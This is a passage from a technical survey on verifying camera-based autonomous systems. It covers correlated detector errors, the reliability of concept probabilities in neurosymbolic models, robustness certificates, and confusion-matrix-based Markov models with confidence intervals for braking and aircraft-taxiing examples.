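Another approach is to give errors a memory. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), a paper about detecting malicious participants in decentralised machine learning, replaces independent detections with a two-state Markov chain. Applied to the crossing, the states are "miss" and "detection". If m is the overall miss rate and ρ is the correlation between one look and the next, the transition probabilities are

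P(miss after a miss) = m + ρ(1 − m)

P(miss after a detection) = m(1 − ρ)

The overall miss rate is m for every value of ρ. In the braking example, the states s1 and s2 already record that the previous look was a miss, so the engineer needs no new states. With a correlation of 0.6, the probability of a miss stays at 0.05 in s0 but rises to 0.62 in s1 and s2. The table gives the result for several correlations, along with the probability that a detector with an error rate of 0.01 makes no mistakes in 50 frames.

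| Correlation between successive looks | Three misses in a row | No errors in 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.0029 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between misses in consecutive frames makes failure to brake about eight times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent. An engineer can estimate the correlation from labelled video by counting how often a miss follows a miss, but cannot estimate it from separate photographs.

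The choice between these two models matters more as the number of looks grows. In the fog example, the correlation between any two looks is 0.17. With three looks, a chain with memory and the same correlation between successive looks gives a failure probability of 0.0022, fairly close to the fog model's 0.0033. With six looks, the chain gives 0.00002 and the fog model 0.00011. The results differ more because correlation in the chain weakens as looks get further apart, while the fog lasts for the whole approach. A measured correlation between neighbouring frames is therefore not enough to determine the risk of a long series of misses.

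Some shared causes of error are already part of the system's state. In the emergency-brake model by Cleaveland and colleagues, the probability of detecting an obstacle depends on its distance. In their synthetic test, it is 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.92 at 10 metres. The model therefore accounts for the tendency of early detection attempts to fail together. Once the distance is known, however, an earlier miss does not change the probability of detection on the next attempt. Their simulator test always used a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle, so differences between obstacles could not cause shared errors. On a real road, a car that is hard to see at 40 metres is probably also hard to see at 35.

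*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, treats such sequences as the real hazard. If a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge the vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The detector's error rate in single frames does not show how often this happens. The paper therefore uses a formula that gives an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence, based on the probabilities of error patterns in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, can cause several errors in a row.

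Video automata must also account for dependence between frames, because the pedestrian persists from one frame to the next. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be in both of two frames or in neither. The detector gives each frame a calibrated score of 0.8, and its errors are independent. The product rule gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that the pedestrian is in both frames. But each score alone implies odds of four to one that the pedestrian is present, and the two together imply odds of 16 to one, so the correct probability is about 0.94.

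The result of 0.94 is higher than either score. It can exceed the upper Fréchet bound of 0.8 because that bound applies only to probabilities that use the same information, and each score uses only its own frame. To calculate the result, the engineer needs models of both the detector's errors and how pedestrians come and go.

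## Are the concept probabilities inside neurosymbolic systems more trustworthy?

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network recognises basic facts about an input, called concepts, such as "red light", and the rules derive an answer from them, such as "stop". In the probabilistic versions, the network's scores serve as the probabilities of the concepts, much as in a video automaton. But developers usually train the network through the rules, adjusting its scores until the answers are right. This training does not necessarily produce better probabilities, because it rewards correct answers, which a system can often reach with the wrong concepts.

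### Neural predicates

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built on ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. A ProbLog program might give a burglary a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm, and Mary, who hears alarms with probability 0.5, calls if she hears it. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world. The facts are independent, so the probability of a world is a product, and the probability of a query is a sum:

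P(query) = Σ P(world), over all worlds in which the query is true

Mary calls in every world where she hears alarms and at least one of the two causes occurs. The total probability of these worlds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. Manhaeve and colleagues allow any network whose output "can be interpreted as a probability", and use a softmax in their experiments. A softmax does not by itself make the scores match observed frequencies.

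The best-known example of a task for neurosymbolic systems is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network scores the first image 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "5", and the second 0.3 for "3" and 0.7 for "5".

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 10 |

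The probability that the sum is 8 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the training label is 8, training raises this probability by raising the scores that lead to it. The training data doesn't label the individual digits, but over many pairs the network learned to recognise them anyway. Manhaeve and colleagues found that the system predicted sums more accurately than an ordinary network trained to output the sum directly. The system could also add three-digit numbers without further training.

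A neural predicate models the distribution of labels given an image, as *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out. Its score is therefore at best a posterior, whereas closed-loop verification needs an observation model.

### Rules over time and safety shields

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) extended the idea to sequences of images. The system tracks a requirement with an automaton, whose states record how far the requirement has progressed. According to *Time to Reason* (2026), the concept scores fill a matrix of transition probabilities at each time step, and the system multiplies its current distribution over states by that matrix. For "a pedestrian eventually appears", the states are "not yet" and "seen". If "pedestrian" scores 0.2 and then 0.5, the probability of "not yet" falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.4. As in a video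 automaton, the result depends on multiplying scores over frames.

Probabilistic logic shields apply neural predicates to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a ProbLog program receives probabilities from images or sensors and computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then changes the policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in state s:

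new probability of a = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_b P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s)

Suppose a car's policy is to drive on with probability 0.8 and brake with probability 0.2, and driving on is unsafe if a pedestrian is on the crossing. If the detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.9, the shield computes a 0.1 probability that driving on is safe, and lowers the probability of driving on from 0.8 to 0.08/0.28 = 0.29. If the detector gives the same pedestrian a score of 0.1, the shield lowers it only to 0.72/0.92 = 0.78.

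*Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that even with accurate scores, a probabilistic logic shield makes unsafe actions rarer but does not rule them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) accurately describes the computed safety as a probability "according to the encoded specification". The car's actual safety on the road also depends on the detector.

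### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system trained only on final answers can learn concepts that do not match their names, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. A network sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

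Suppose the rule at a crossing is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data contain only images and the correct action. The network might similarly learn to report every pedestrian as a red light.

| Scene | "Pedestrian" score | "Red light" score | Probability of "stop" | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, green light | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | stop |
| empty crossing, red light | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | stop |
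| empty crossing, green light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | go |

Every action is correct, so testing the actions would not reveal the problem. But an engineer who used the "pedestrian" score in a Markov chain would conclude that the crossing is almost always empty. If a developer reused the concepts in an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must stop for people, the vehicle would keep driving towards pedestrians.

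Recalibration cannot repair this score, because all three scenes have the same "pedestrian" score of 0.01 and would all receive the same new one.

### Measuring and reducing false confidence

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) measures how confident neurosymbolic systems are in their concepts. One of its tests, MNIST-Half, uses sums of the digits 0 to 4 but leaves most combinations out of training. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) lists the training sums in its version of this test as 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right. On 3 + 4, which is not in the training set, it would answer 5 instead of 7.

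BEARS, a method proposed by Marconato and colleagues, makes a system less confident in concepts that the training answers cannot determine. It trains several networks in turn, usually five to ten, and rewards each one for correct answers and for predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. It then averages their concept scores. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light" and another labels both "pedestrian", the average score for each of these two concepts is 0.5. Both networks still recognise green lights, so the green-light score stays high.

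The table shows the ECE on MNIST-Half.

| System | Sums, familiar | Digits, familiar | Digits, unfamiliar sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| with an ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| with BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

DeepProbLog's probabilities for familiar sums were almost perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities for the individual digits in those sums were badly wrong, and it recognised fewer than half of the digits. A low calibration error for a system's answers is therefore no evidence that its concept probabilities are calibrated.

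The same thing happened with real dashcam images. On BDD-OIA, a dataset where the task is to predict which actions are safe, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.72 for actions but only 0.34 for concepts such as "pedestrian". BEARS lowered the joint ECE from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the group that determines whether to drive forward or stop.

These are large improvements, but the scores are still poor inputs for a model checker. A score of 0.5 from BEARS can mean that "pedestrian" stands for different things in different networks. If pedestrians cause only 10 per cent of the stops and red lights cause the rest, a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" in every scene with a stop is far too high.

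Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the most direct remedy is to label the concepts, which is expensive. BEARS can reduce the cost by identifying the most uncertain examples to label. In a test with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90 per cent, while random selection levelled off at around 75 per cent. Ordinary object detectors such as YOLO largely avoid reasoning shortcuts because they learn from labelled objects, but their scores still have the usual problems of detector scores.

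### The dispute over independence

Most neurosymbolic systems assume that concepts are independent given the image. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green, but never both. The correct score for each colour is 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four combinations, including "both" and "neither", even though each score is calibrated. A video automaton that multiplies the scores of several propositions in a frame makes the same error.

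van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the assumption also distorts training. If a system learns from the rule that red and green are never lit together, training tries to maximise

P(rule holds) = 1 − P(red) · P(green)

With both scores at 0.5, this is 0.75. It reaches 1 only if one of the scores is 0, so training pushes the network to rule out one colour with certainty, even when nothing in the image indicates which. The researchers prove more generally that a network with independent concepts can satisfy a rule with certainty only by giving some concepts scores of exactly 0 or 1, and those scores alone must guarantee the rule.

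In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) blame the training data instead. The 2024 analysis used only examples that obey the rule, whereas the standard method also uses examples that break it. They tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where 1 stood for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one. When training included both kinds of pairs, two independent networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. When trained only on pairs that obeyed the rule, the system classified both lamps as off in every image.

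They also tested a single network with one softmax over all four combinations, which can represent any dependence between the lamps. It did worse than the independent networks, assigning all three permitted combinations to the same output. They argue that assuming independence does not limit which distributions DeepProbLog can represent, because the language is Turing-complete (it can express any computation).

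Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) respond in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that DeepProbLog can represent dependent concepts only if the programmer adds facts to the program, much as an engineer adds a hidden fog condition to the braking model. Standard benchmarks fix the program, so the systems tested on them lack such facts. They also consider the lamp test too easy because it contains no reasoning shortcut. Only a pair of 1s breaks the rule, so those examples show the network what a 1 looks like. They instead used a task where the label shows only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are the same or different. Swapping the names of the digits leaves every label correct. All 20 of their independent networks solved the task, but 11 had swapped the digits.

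A network that treats the two digits as independent cannot represent uncertainty about such a swap and still solve the task. It would have to give each digit a score of 0.5, which would make the probability that the digits differ 0.5 as well. A network that models dependence can give a probability of 0.5 each to "0 then 1" and "1 then 0", so the probability that the digits differ is still 1. The researchers prove that independent networks can represent this kind of uncertainty only in rare cases, such as when the answer depends on only one of the two concepts.

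However, modelling dependence is not enough. The table shows the ECE of the concepts in both tasks. The "spreading" loss rewards a network for dividing probability equally among all concept combinations that fit the label. An autoregressive network predicts the concepts one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones.

| Network and training loss | Lamp task, no shortcut | Same-or-different task, shortcut |
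|---|---|---|
| independent, standard loss | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| one softmax, spreading loss | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| autoregressive, standard loss | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| autoregressive, spreading loss | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The single softmax has low errors in both columns, but it got only 76 per cent of the concepts right in the lamp task, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the independent networks. No combination was best on both tasks.

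The two sides' experiments are compatible. The independence assumption did no harm when the training labels determined the concepts, but it prevented the network from representing uncertainty when the labels left the concepts ambiguous. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires themselves list reasoning shortcuts as a remaining complication. An engineer who knows only that a trained system's answers are correct cannot tell which case applies without checking some of its concept predictions against concept labels.

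### Diffusion models and softer rules

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, offer a way to model dependence in larger problems. Their network starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps. Within a step it treats the concepts as independent, which keeps the computation manageable, but each step takes account of the concepts already filled in. If the network has filled in "red", it can give "green" a low score in the next step.

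On MNIST-Half, the better-calibrated of two variants had a concept ECE of 0.05 on familiar sums and 0.11 on unfamiliar ones, far below the figures for BEARS. It recognised 71 per cent of the digits in familiar sums but got only 28 per cent of the unfamiliar sums right. In a harder test with even and odd digits, its concept ECE was 0.03 on familiar data, although only 20 per cent of its concepts were correct. Its scores were low enough to match this accuracy, but they would give a model checker little information about which digits were present.

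The results on driving images were less favourable to the diffusion model. Its concept ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.39 for DeepProbLog and 0.16 for BEARS. These figures are not comparable with those of Marconato and colleagues, who reported a joint concept ECE of 0.84 for DeepProbLog on the same dataset.

Song and Hoehndorf keep the independent network and add background knowledge during training. For example, a soft rule that red and green lights exclude each other lowers the probability of "both" by a chosen factor. If all four combinations start at 0.25 and the factor is 0.1, the probability of "both" falls to about 0.03. A strict rule would set it to 0. They prove that a wrong strict rule can exclude the true combination, while a wrong soft rule has a limited effect. Their experiments show gains only when the added knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the training labels leave open.

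Another approach is to output sets of possible concepts and answers instead of a single score, as in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026).

### What a robustness certificate covers

Some neurosymbolic systems come with a formal guarantee about their probabilities. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a system's output can change when its input changes slightly. For an image x and a maximum change ε, they look for the lowest and highest output probabilities over all images within distance ε of x.

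In their main example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Since the car either brakes or accelerates, the probability that the rule holds is

P(rule holds) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car in front))

With scores of 0.7 for "brake", 0.3 for "accelerate", 0.6 for "red light" and 0.8 for "car in front", this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Suppose small changes to the image can move "brake" between 0.6 and 0.8, "red light" between 0.5 and 0.7, and "car in front" between 0.7 and 0.9. The result then stays between 0.612 and 0.83. This range is above 0.5, so the system is robust for this image by the researchers' criterion.

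Finding the exact limits can require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of the lowest and highest values of n scores. Manginas and colleagues therefore use a faster method that may give a wider interval but never one that is too narrow. In the example, ignoring the link between "brake" and "accelerate" gives limits of 0.606 and 0.86, which is less precise but still enough to prove that the output stays above 0.5.

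The certificate describes the system's output, and none of the steps compares that output with what happens on the road. A network that ignores the image and always gives "red light" a score of 0.6 would be perfectly robust. A system that consistently reports every pedestrian as a red light could be too. The certificate also covers only small changes to a particular image, whereas fog or a new city can change an image far more.

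The interval from 0.612 to 0.83 therefore cannot serve as bounds on a transition probability in an interval MDP, because those bounds have to contain the event's true frequency, which here could be 0.3 or 0.99. The certificate rules out one specific fault, a barely visible change to the image that pushes the output below 0.5.

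## Can measured error rates take the place of scores?

An engineer can avoid using the detector's scores by running the detector on images from each true state of the world and counting how often it gives each output. These measured frequencies form the observation model, so poor calibration of the scores does no harm. The model's accuracy depends instead on how many images there are, how much they vary within each state, and whether they resemble those the detector will receive in use.

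### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

In 2021, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the construction for a car that drives towards a stretch of pavement. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing is on the pavement, and this does not change during a run. At every step the detector names one of the three, and the controller treats the answer as correct. Their example uses this confusion matrix:

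| Detector's answer | Pedestrian there | Object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "nothing" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The algorithm builds one Markov chain for each true situation, adding up the frequencies of all answers that lead to the same move.

The car must stop just before the pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. A car that starts at ten cells per step can only stop in time by slowing down at each of ten steps. The controller also slows down for objects, so the detector can answer "pedestrian" or "object" at the first nine steps but must answer "pedestrian" at the last. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 0.09. Mistaking the pedestrian for an object causes a failure only at the tenth step. Because this depends on the controller, it cannot be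 determined from the detector's accuracy alone.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's balance between missed pedestrians and false reports. A detector that misses fewer pedestrians makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there is none. Engineers often choose this balance by rule of thumb. With the Markov chain, they can compute both probabilities for each candidate threshold.

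### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, the taxiway network, using 11,108 images with known aircraft positions. They divided the distance from the centre line into five ranges and the heading into three. The table gives the measured frequencies for heading.

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
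| straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The overall accuracy for heading is 70 per cent, but the network recognises a left heading almost every time and a right heading only half the time. A model built from the overall accuracy would miss this difference.

The researchers combined these frequencies with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and published the PRISM code. With their transition probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 0.009 probability of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and a 0.017 probability of turning by more than 35 degrees. Most of these failures begin when the network reports a left heading although the aircraft is pointing straight. The controller turns right to correct it, and the network then fails to recognise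 that the aircraft is now pointing right.

A run-time guard makes both failures less likely. On a separate set of 5,554 images, the researchers looked for patterns of network activity that accompanied large errors. When such a pattern appears, the system discards the image and takes another. The guard rejects 1,983 of the 11,108 images, and heading accuracy on the rest is 76 per cent. The same three-step calculation with the new frequencies gives probabilities of 0.004 and 0.008, less than half the original values.

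The model treats heading errors and position errors as independent, although a single bad image could cause both. It also assumes that the guard passes 82 per cent of images in every state, but the rate varies from 79 to 95 per cent depending on the true heading. More detailed counts from the same images would remove both simplifications.

### Splitting the images by a check

TaxiNet's guard throws away the images that fail. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, keep them and let the controller respond to the result of the check. Their method, DeepDECS, runs one or more yes-or-no checks on every input. With n checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, and each combination v gets its own confusion matrix C_v. The probability that the network outputs class k′ and the checks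 give result v, when the true class is k, is

P(k′, v | k) = C_v[k, k′] / (number of test inputs of class k)

For each true class, these probabilities add up to 1 over all outputs and check results.

Suppose 1,000 images show a pedestrian. The check passes for 800 of them, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of those. The check fails for the other 200, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 40. The overall miss rate is 5 per cent, but a car that slows down whenever the check fails would miss a pedestrian without slowing down in only 1 per cent of the images.

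Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never rules out a controller that was possible without it, since the new controller can ignore the check's result. They assume that the probabilities are known. When test images are limited, each extra check leaves fewer images for each confusion matrix, which makes the frequencies less certain.

Their two checks are a confidence threshold, which the network's calibrated confidence must exceed, and a robustness check, which tests whether small changes to the input would leave the answer unchanged. They tested both in a system that watches a driver and sounds an alert when attention drops. The aim was to keep both risk and nuisance low, and they measured how far the best available trade-offs were from those possible with perfect perception. This distance was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence threshold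 and 41 with both. In a second test, with a robot that avoids collisions, the distances were 0.20, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, in the same order. A confidence score can therefore give the controller useful information even if it never appears in the model as a probability.

### Keeping the score as an output

A single threshold divides the scores into two groups, but the same counting works for any number of score ranges if each range is treated as a separate detector output. Here are invented counts for the crossing, based on the highest-scoring pedestrian box in each image.

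| Score range | 1,000 images with a pedestrian | 1,000 images of an empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| high: 0.8 or more | 850 | 10 |
| middle: 0.4 to 0.8 | 100 | 90 |
| low: under 0.4, or no box | 50 | 900 |

The transition probabilities for a crossing with a pedestrian are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Images with no detection count as "low", so the model still includes missed pedestrians.

Scores in the middle range, around 0.6, can be misleading because they occur almost as often on an empty crossing as on an occupied one. If pedestrians are present in 2 per cent of images, a middle score raises the probability of a pedestrian only to 2.2 per cent, while a high score raises it to 63 per cent.

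An engineer can now compare braking rules. The table assumes three looks per approach that are independent given the true state.

| The car brakes if it gets | Fails to brake for a pedestrian | Brakes for an empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| any score of 0.4 or more | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| any score of 0.8 or more | 0.0034 | 0.03 |
| one high score or two middle scores | 0.0009 | 0.05 |

The third rule fails about a quarter as often as the second and brakes unnecessarily about a fifth as often as the first. A model with one threshold could not represent the third rule. The Markov chain needs a few extra states to record whether a middle score has already occurred.

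The scores only sort the images here, so they have to separate occupied crossings from empty ones, but they don't have to be calibrated.

More ranges preserve more of the score's information but need more data. With ten ranges and 20 states, the engineer must estimate 200 frequencies. The engineer should also choose the limits of the ranges using different images from those used for counting. Otherwise the limits may fit accidents of the sample and make the detector look better than it is.

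### What a limited number of images can show

If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 300 test images for one state, its measured miss rate is zero. But a detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would also pass this test about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, the engineer can therefore claim only that the miss rate is at most about 1 per cent. In general, n images without a miss support an upper limit of about 3/n. To show that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 images without a miss for each state the claim covers.

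If the detector misses 15 pedestrians in 300 images, the measured rate is 5 per cent and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8 per cent. The earlier interval MDP example used these limits, and its highest failure probability was 19 times the lowest.

A model with many states needs many intervals, and each one has some chance of excluding the true rate. If a model has 20 intervals, the engineer can construct each at 99.75 per cent confidence and, by the union bound, be 95 per cent confident that all of them are right. At this stricter level, 300 images without a miss give an upper limit on the miss rate of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

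Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a more direct method, using a tool called FACT to calculate a confidence interval for the satisfaction probability from the counts for all transitions. FACT became too slow beyond three control steps, even with two hours of computing time. PRISM, working from single estimates, analysed a model with a horizon about ten times as long in less than 0.1 seconds.

To get as far as three steps, the researchers also had to delete every transition that had not occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was reported as "right", but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent. Including such transitions in a smaller analysis hardly changed the interval. Deleting them could matter more for rarer and more serious failures, since one deleted transition might be the only route to the failure state.

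### When the error rate varies within a state

A detector usually finds a car at 30 metres more often than at 40 metres. If the model uses a single state for this whole range, the measured frequency is an average, and collecting more data will not make it correct at both ends.

In their emergency-brake model, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. Then they fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection rate at all distances. They use the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within a bin to estimate how much the rate varies there, and extend the bin's interval by that amount in both directions.

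In their synthetic test, for example, the true detection rate is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. With plenty of data, the confidence interval for the average rate across this bin might run from 0.48 to 0.52, which contains neither value. The rate falls by 0.24 across the bin, and extending the interval by that amount at each end gives 0.24 to 0.76, which contains both. For a bin from 34 to 36 metres, the extension is only 0.05. Narrow bins need less extension, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider.

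The researchers tested the method with YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drove towards a stationary car 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave them 181,000 images with known distances. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. 330 runs ended in a crash, so the true probability of a crash was between 0.62 and 0.70, with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows whether the safety probabilities from each type of model agreed with this result.

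| How the model gets its detection rates | Agreement with the test runs |
|---|---|
| measured frequency in each bin, without intervals | at no bin width |
| confidence intervals only | only for narrow bins |
| confidence intervals of the logistic curve | not for narrow bins |
| confidence intervals, extended with the curve | at every bin width |

The first row is a later method by Badithela and colleagues that uses a separate confusion matrix for each distance range. Its failure shows that replacing scores with measured frequencies is not enough. The third row shows the risk of trusting a fitted curve. The curve alone gave almost perfect results in the synthetic test, where the true detection rate followed a logistic function exactly. YOLO11's detection rate did not follow a logistic function, and the curve's narrow intervals were wrong.

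The extended intervals can be very wide, especially for large bins, and they are guaranteed to be safe only if the true rate varies no more within a bin than the extension allows. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this was largely the case in their tests. But a logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall. If a reflection made the obstacle hard to see between 22 and 24 metres, the curve would smooth over the dip, and the extension could be too small.

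### Errors that last for several frames

Models built from a confusion matrix still treat repeated looks at the same state as independent. In the example by Badithela and colleagues, the probability of stopping for the pedestrian is 0.09 under this assumption. If the detector had the same confusion matrix but produced the same output at all ten steps, the car would stop whenever that output was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 0.67.

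TaxiNet's guard has the opposite problem. The system aborts if ten images in a row fail the check. If each image fails independently with a probability of 0.18, this happens about once in 30 million attempts. But if glare causes the first failure, the next image will probably fail too, so the system may abort far more often than the model predicts.

Dependence between frames also affects the confidence intervals. The 181,000 frames from CARLA come from only 500 drives, and the car moved about 0.6 metres between frames. A five-metre bin contains around 4,300 frames. If these were independent, an ordinary 95 per cent interval for a detection rate near one half would extend 1.5 percentage points either side. If all the frames from each drive within the bin succeeded or failed together, there would be only 500 independent results, and the interval would extend 4.4 points either side. The allowance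 for variation within the bin made the intervals much wider anyway, which may have hidden this problem in the tests.

The engineer can measure some of the dependence from labelled video, as with misses in the braking chain. With three score ranges, this requires nine frequencies per state instead of three, and these can still understate the risk from a lasting cause such as fog.

Testing the complete system, as Cleaveland and colleagues did, checks all these assumptions together. This works well when failures are common. But to confirm a failure probability of 0.000125, an engineer would need about 24,000 approaches without a failure, and people usually build models to avoid that much testing.

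### When the conditions change

Error rates measured in one place can be wrong in another, just as a recalibration map can. If an engineer can list the conditions in advance and has images from each, the simplest remedy is a separate table of error rates for each condition, like the bright and dark tables that Watson and colleagues made for TaxiNet. They define a scenario as 20 time steps in one lighting condition and calculate the probability of failure over two consecutive scenarios. The aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 0.9.

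| First scenario, second scenario | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| one table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table gives a probability ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. It models the light as changing at random from one step to the next.

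Sometimes an engineer knows which conditions can occur but not their order. Watson and colleagues derive a limit for this case. They look for a set of starting conditions with two properties: from anywhere in the set, each scenario fails with a probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that does not fail ends the scenario in the set again. The probability of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

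1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet they found such a set with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark. The limit is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five, too high to be of much use. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, and the limit for ten scenarios is 0.10. The researchers warn that their models are highly simplified and that the probabilities should not be taken literally. The comparison still gives an operator a clear reason to keep this aircraft off dark taxiways.

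For a place that is not on the list, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* offers a guarantee that becomes weaker when new data conflict with the model. The method first builds an interval MDP from the original data and computes a lower limit on the probability of safety. It then uses labelled data from the new place to estimate how likely the error rates there are to fall within the model's intervals. The final guarantee is that, with a confidence equal to this estimate, the probability of safety is at least the computed limit.

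To calculate the confidence for one state, the method first treats all possible error rates as equally likely, then updates their probabilities with the new counts. Suppose the model allows miss rates from 3 to 8 per cent. If the detector misses 10 of 200 pedestrians in a new city, the probability that the true rate is in this range is about 0.9. If it misses 30, the probability is below 0.001, and the old result no longer supports any claim about the new city.

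The researchers tested this on a simulated agent that moves to a target whose position it can only estimate. The model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.58. In four sets of data from the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with strongly biased estimates, the agent succeeded in 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs, and the confidence was 0.0000 every time.

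The separation is clear, but the test was easy. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether the model still applied there, and engineers most need help with these moderate changes. The confidence was also well below 1 when nothing had changed. Wider intervals would raise it but lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

The reported confidence is the median over all states, but the theorem covers the most cautious version of the method. The median can be high even when agreement is very poor in some states. For example, a car's model might have a separate state for each of five distances. If the detector's error rates match the model at the four farthest distances, the median can be high even though the detector fails at the closest, where the car has no time left to correct a miss. The researchers chose the median because states with little data would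 otherwise dominate the result. For a safety analysis, collecting more data in those states would be better.

When the confidence is low, the engineer can build a new model from the new counts. The 30 misses in 200 images give an interval from about 10 to 21 per cent for the miss rate, so the probability of failing to brake over three independent looks is between 0.001 and 0.009. Replacing the numbers and rerunning PRISM takes little time. Most of the work is collecting labelled images for every state in the new city, including the close-range views in which a miss is most dangerous.

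## What can intervals and prediction sets guarantee instead?

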